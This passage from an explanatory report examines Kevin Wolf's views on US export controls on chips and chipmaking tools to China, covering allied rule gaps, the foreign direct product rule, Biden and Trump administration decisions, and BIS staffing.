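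His plan would help less once a machine is inside China. A group of lawmakers complained that inspection visits there need approval from Chinese authorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China*. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told Congress that some unlisted factories connected to Huawei stand across the street from factories on the Entity List. A supplier can legally ship a tool to an unlisted factory, and allied investigators may never learn that someone has moved it to the listed one.

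### The test case: chipmaking tools

Chipmaking tools are a good test of Wolf's argument because a few companies in three countries dominate the market. Wolf, Ball and Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, testified before the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 20 November 2025. McGuire, who had worked on these controls in government, described how far allied rules still fell short of American ones.

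| What the rules cover | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Listed advanced tools, anywhere in China | Restricted | Restricted, but some lithography machines that can make advanced chips are still allowed |
| Other tools for advanced Chinese factories | All restricted | Only certain advanced tools restricted |
| Servicing at those factories | Americans may not do it | Largely allowed |
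| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Most of these companies are on the Entity List | Allowed, except parts specially designed for tools restricted throughout China |

The last three rows closely match the gaps that Wolf described to the US-China commission eighteen months earlier. Servicing may matter most. China makes all its advanced AI chips using deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. McGuire said that China probably couldn't keep these machines running without help from ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of them.

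Allied companies have also taken advantage of their freedom to sell. McGuire cited a congressional investigation into ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker. Between 2022 and 2024, their revenue from Chinese organisations that American firms could not supply more than tripled, while their total revenue from China grew by only half. Ball called the result the "worst of both worlds" and said Tokyo Electron could sell tools that do the same job as restricted American ones.

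These figures support Wolf's argument, but they overstate the loss to American companies. ASML's main product is lithography machines, which no American company makes, so those sales didn't replace American ones. Tokyo Electron's sales are much better evidence because that company competes directly with Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three big American toolmakers.

American toolmakers were also still doing very well in China two years after the October 7 rule, although they had lost particular customers. They sold more than $20 billion worth of tools there in 2024, according to McGuire, while ASML and Tokyo Electron together sold a little over $17 billion. China provided 42 per cent of Lam's revenue, 41 per cent of KLA's and 36 per cent of Applied's, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *New Investigation Reveals US and Allied Companies Boosted CCP's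 Semiconductor*. The figure for Tokyo Electron was 44 per cent.

That could change quickly, because Beijing could tell state-owned companies to buy Chinese tools whatever Washington does. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that these companies accounted for 69 per cent of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024.

### Persuade the allies, or compel them?

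McGuire wanted to extend American rules to allied companies. In December 2024 BIS had applied the foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made tools but exempted products from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. He proposed suspending the exemptions and restoring them for each country that matched the American controls. He said Washington had used the same method to build the coalition against Russia.

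McGuire's proposal depends on rejecting Wolf's claim about designing out American technology. McGuire argued that a foreign toolmaker couldn't escape the rule by replacing a few American parts, because every tool contains advanced chips and nobody can make those without American technology. The company would have to remove that technology from the entire chip supply chain.

Wolf has said that every foundry uses some American tools. But he told the commission in 2024 that the rule's effect on foreign-made goods would be "fleeting" over the medium and long term.

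For chipmaking tools, McGuire has the better argument, at least for the next several years. Wolf's account fits products with a few replaceable American parts, and he gives no example of a toolmaker that has avoided the rule by redesigning its machines. But McGuire's evidence is also thin. He noted that American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese factories slowed in the three months after the December 2024 rule. The slowdown shows how American companies responded to a rule that closed a loophole for their overseas subsidiaries, which is weak evidence of what ASML would do over ten years.

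*Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), an AI-written summary from Citizen Portal, reports that Wolf urged lawmakers at the hearing to define loopholes precisely and look for measures that work without unduly harming American industry. "If something warrants control because of national security concerns", he said, "it should be controlled. If not, then not."

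That principle doesn't settle whether Washington should compel its allies. Wolf told the commission in 2024 that allied controls couldn't rest on "arm-twisting" alone. But in the same testimony he floated requiring licences for exports of certain items to allies until they adopted the same controls, which is a milder version of McGuire's bargain.

Ball wanted to try diplomacy first, then use the foreign direct product rule if that didn't succeed soon. That seems the most sensible order, but by November 2025 diplomacy had been under way for three years. It had produced useful lists of restricted tools but almost nothing on servicing or components. Using the rule would close those gaps faster, but it would also confirm the suspicion Wolf keeps hearing abroad that the controls serve only American interests. According to Medill on the Hill, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove complained at the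 hearing that Trump had turned controls into a negotiating tool. Her complaint suggests that persuasion was getting harder as well.

Neither approach deals with China's own toolmakers, who gain customers whenever foreign companies can't sell. According to McGuire, they had 14 per cent of their home market in 2023 and 3.2 per cent of the world market, after more than doubling their share since 2020. He estimated that a factory using only Chinese tools could probably make chips no better than those first sold in 2004. Wolf's regime would stop allied companies from replacing American suppliers, but it would also leave more of the market to Chinese toolmakers. Wolf has heard critics abroad say that Washington's openness about its aims has already sped up the toolmakers' work.

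In 2026 Congress moved towards tighter controls. The lawmakers in the Tom's Hardware report proposed banning sales of all chipmaking equipment to China except tools that China can make itself. That exception would fit Wolf's view that regulators should list only what they can realistically keep from a buyer. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export control bills despite industry concerns about new limits on chip tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). Two months later, Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed a section on the "multilateral alignment" of hardware controls.

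## How has he judged the Biden and Trump administrations?

Wolf thinks an administration should state the security problem behind a control and keep trade aims out of the solution. He says the first Trump administration never stated the problem, and the Biden administration did so only in its second year. He has fewer known remarks on the second Trump administration, mostly about its deals with Beijing and the loss of staff at BIS.

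### Keeping trade aims out

The principle about trade comes from Wolf's time in office, when the mantra was that officials did "not pick winners and losers". On the ITIF podcast, Wolf said his office "absolutely" considered a control's economic impact, but only to make sure the control restricted no more and no less than security required.

Military radars and 5G networks, for example, use the same microwave circuit. If a proposed performance limit would also cover ordinary phone equipment, the lost sales are a good reason to look for a narrower limit.

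Wolf treated helping American industry as a job for policies other than export controls. He distinguished the "keep away" strategy of export controls from a "run faster" strategy, which includes the CHIPS Act's subsidies for American chipmaking.

In practice he draws the line less sharply than the mantra suggests. Rob Atkinson, ITIF's president and the podcast's co-host, proposed openly controlling technology that strengthens China's industrial base even if it doesn't directly help the Chinese military. Wolf didn't object, but replied that the statute left room for broad definitions of national security and that officials had to define the problem first. He also said his proposed regime of allies could deal with "strategic economic dominance", by which he seems to mean China's pursuit of it.

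Wolf accepts that a rival's economic plans can threaten security, but he objects to controls that serve only to help American companies. He says that when he was in government, officials deliberately kept trade policy out of export controls.

### The first Trump administration

Wolf complains that the first Trump administration "asked questions and gave lists" but never defined what national security meant beyond weapons. He told Schneider that it had issued various rules without a clear vision of the threat from China.

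The first Trump administration built a tool that the Biden administration relied on. When BIS first restricted foreign-made chips for Huawei in May 2020, Wolf said the step appeared to be "a novel, complex expansion of U.S. export controls", according to Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Quoted in Media on New Huawei Trade Restrictions* (2020). Officials could take that step without defining national security because they already knew which company worried them. They need a definition more when choosing which technologies to restrict, since almost any advanced product could help an army somehow.

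Wolf doesn't treat this as a partisan failing. He said the Biden team was "largely quiet" on the subject too, until Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Sullivan's speech

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan said the United States had previously taken a "sliding scale" approach, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

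On a sliding scale, officials can approve an older chip once American companies have a better one, so the chips that China may buy keep improving. Officials who want the largest possible lead would instead keep the limit fixed, so the gap would widen as American chips improve.

Wolf said on the ITIF podcast that nobody had written the sliding scale down as a rule, but that it had been licensing practice for about thirty years, a period that includes his own time in charge.

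He told Schneider that Sullivan's speech was "a transformational document". Officials had long justified controls by linking an item to a weapon. Wolf understood Sullivan to no longer require that link, because he treated advanced chips and supercomputers as a threat in themselves. In Akin Gump's *ChinaTalk Podcast Features Kevin Wolf on New Tech Export Controls* (2022), Wolf describes the rules that followed as a "fundamental shift in the definition of national security". He considered the speech the first coherent account of the subject from any senior official in either administration or in Congress.

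Beyond chips, Sullivan also named biotechnology and clean technology as "force multipliers" and called leadership in each a national security imperative. That could easily describe a plan for economic leadership. Schneider raised a similar reading of the October 7 rule with Wolf, suggesting that America might simply want a long-term economic edge.

Wolf answered that nothing in the rule pointed to a purely economic goal. He admitted the overwhelming majority of uses for the restricted items were commercial, but said a modern military needs advanced computing, which depends on the chips, tools and people the rule covers. That is a fair reading of the text, though the text can't show what every official hoped to gain.

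### His verdict on the Biden rules

Wolf spoke warmly of the October 7 rule, though his clients had to comply with it. He thanked BIS's leaders and staff, called the rule "direct and responsive" to the threat from China, and said it was "not a broad decoupling agenda" because BIS had tried to spare the supply chains for older, widely available chips. His reservations were that companies had no chance to comment beforehand and that no ally had yet joined.

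He gave that praise the weekend after the rule came out but was less positive later. The October 2023 update didn't address his main worry, and by May 2024 he thought the parts of the rule that no ally had copied were losing their effect. Overall, he seems to think the Biden administration defined the problem well and wrote a good rule but didn't get enough allies to join.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

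In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, sorted countries into tiers, and added controls on some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

Industry, allied countries and members of Congress pushed back against the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told BIS officers not to enforce the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported.

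That note comes from Wolf's firm but doesn't give his opinion, and he has no known comment on the rule or its withdrawal. His principles don't make clear what he would think of the rule either. He generally thinks it unwise to impose licence requirements on friendly countries without their agreement, as the rule would have done. But in 2024 he floated requiring licences for some exports to allies until they matched American controls.

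The rule then stayed on the books for eighteen months, and companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied. BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At the same time, BIS added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, so it still restricts exports to some countries other than China, as the Diffusion Rule did. The government had also begun controlling AI models by another route in June 2026, when it placed export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both, as Masnick (2026) reported.

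### The H20 and the 15 per cent payment

The second Trump administration has moved its policy on chips for China back towards the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected. It halted sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's similar MI308 in April 2025 over security concerns, then told the companies in July that they could resume. In August, Trump confirmed that both would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to Fortune (2025). He had originally wanted 20 per cent.

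David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, defended the reversal by saying that H20 sales would stop Huawei from gaining a bigger share of the global market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Lutnick also called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best chip" and said the sales were part of negotiations to get rare earths from China, according to The Sun's *Trump considers allowing Nvidia to sell AI chips in China*. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons.

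Wolf is not known to have commented on the reversal or the payment, but his standard helps sort these reasons. Sacks's argument resembles Wolf's warning about counterproductive controls, and it is strongest for chips that Huawei can nearly match.

Lutnick's hope of lasting dependence is less plausible. The Congressional Research Service notes that China already pursues technological self-reliance and restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies become more capable. Beijing therefore has strong reason to end its dependence once it has a substitute.

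The link to rare earths is harder to reconcile with Wolf's standard because it makes a security decision part of a trade. The H20 is just as useful to the Chinese military whatever Beijing offers in return. One could argue that the bargain helps security overall because American arms makers need rare earths too, but that argument doesn't apply to the 15 per cent payment, which has no effect on who uses the chip or why.

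Sullivan's own view hadn't changed. He said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation".

### The H200

In January 2026, BIS began reviewing H200 sales case by case. The H200 is more powerful than the H20 but is not Nvidia's best chip. By 11 May, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). This was about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, and the Defense Department has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

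Many of those chips may never have reached China. Nvidia described its shipments as limited, and by November 2026 it had stopped shipping H200s there even though it had approvals. BIS still licenses such chips under the January rule, which a spokesperson said imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place."

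Wolf is not known to have commented on the H200 decision either. The approvals fit poorly with both of the approaches he has described. A government seeking the largest possible lead would keep these chips out of China. The older practice generally allowed sales of commercial goods to commercial buyers, but it also required officials to consider whether a sale might help China's military, and the Defense Department's findings make that a serious question for all four companies. BIS may have addressed it through the strict conditions that Nvidia says came with its licences.

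Critics who want tighter controls say China is also getting advanced chips illegally. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) cited recent news of chip smuggling and loopholes as a sign that "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had got past the controls. If so, a stricter H200 rule would solve only part of the problem, and BIS would also need enough staff to catch smugglers.

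### The Affiliates Rule and the deal with Beijing

Companies on the Entity List have long been able to buy through subsidiaries with different names. On 30 September 2025, BIS tried to fix this with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the owners' restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by companies on the Entity List or certain other lists. BIS added the owners' stakes together, according to the law firm WSGR, so two listed companies with 25 per cent each were enough. Timura and Toussaint (2026) reported in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that the rule covered tens of thousands of additional parties.

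The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks. On 30 October the United States announced that it would suspend the rule for a year, and in return China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths for the same period, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it through 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the restrictions will then return.

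In his December 2025 interview, Wolf explained why the deals over rare earths and affiliates were "unprecedented", according to TaiwanPlus. The programme's summary doesn't include his reasons, but his account of his own time in office suggests one. Officials then kept trade policy out of export controls, so they would not have offered to suspend a control in a trade negotiation.

He had come close to saying this in November, ten days after the suspension took effect, when he told the House subcommittee that an item either warrants control for security reasons or it doesn't. He was talking about chipmaking tools, but the same reasoning applies to the Affiliates Rule. Either subsidiaries of listed companies are dangerous and the United States has agreed to tolerate the danger for more than a year, or they aren't and BIS had no good reason to restrict tens of thousands of them.

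The administration can answer that China's rare-earth controls were a threat too, and that the deal suspended them. That may well have been worth giving up a new rule for more than a year, but doing so could make later controls harder to defend. Representative Kamlager-Dove warned at the November hearing that other countries could now see new restrictions as a restart of the trade war, according to Medill on the Hill. Wolf's plan for allied controls depends on persuading those countries that the restrictions are about security. Prokerala's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026) reported that Abby Warren, Trump's nominee for Wolf's old post, promised senators in July 2026 to work closely with allies. The deal has probably made that harder.

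### Staff at BIS

At the same hearing, Representative Julie Johnson asked the witnesses about turnover at BIS. Wolf attributed the staffing gaps to the administration's layoffs and wider restructuring of the federal government, according to Medill on the Hill.

Two months after Wolf asked Congress for more experts and Mandarin speakers at BIS, the bureau's need for them grew when case-by-case review replaced a presumption of denial. Officials had been able to refuse most applications without much research, but now they have to find out who owns the buyer, what it does with its computers and whether it works with the military, often from Chinese-language records.

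BIS was already showing signs of strain. In January 2026, Timura and Toussaint reported that it was taking longer to process licences than at any time in more than thirty years and adding far fewer names to the Entity List. Nvidia later said that its H200 licences had taken more than half a year. Lost staff may not be the main cause, since the administration's wish to avoid upsetting Beijing could also explain both changes. Timura and Toussaint said enforcement had held up better, and Lutnick promised a "dramatic increase" in it.

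By November 2026, some of the criticism was coming from inside the government. Broadband Breakfast reported that Bessent said he was frustrated by Commerce's delay in restricting Nvidia exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce officials described "chaos" under Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

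Wolf describes a process in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a rule after other departments have reviewed and cleared it. When BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips that month, it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.
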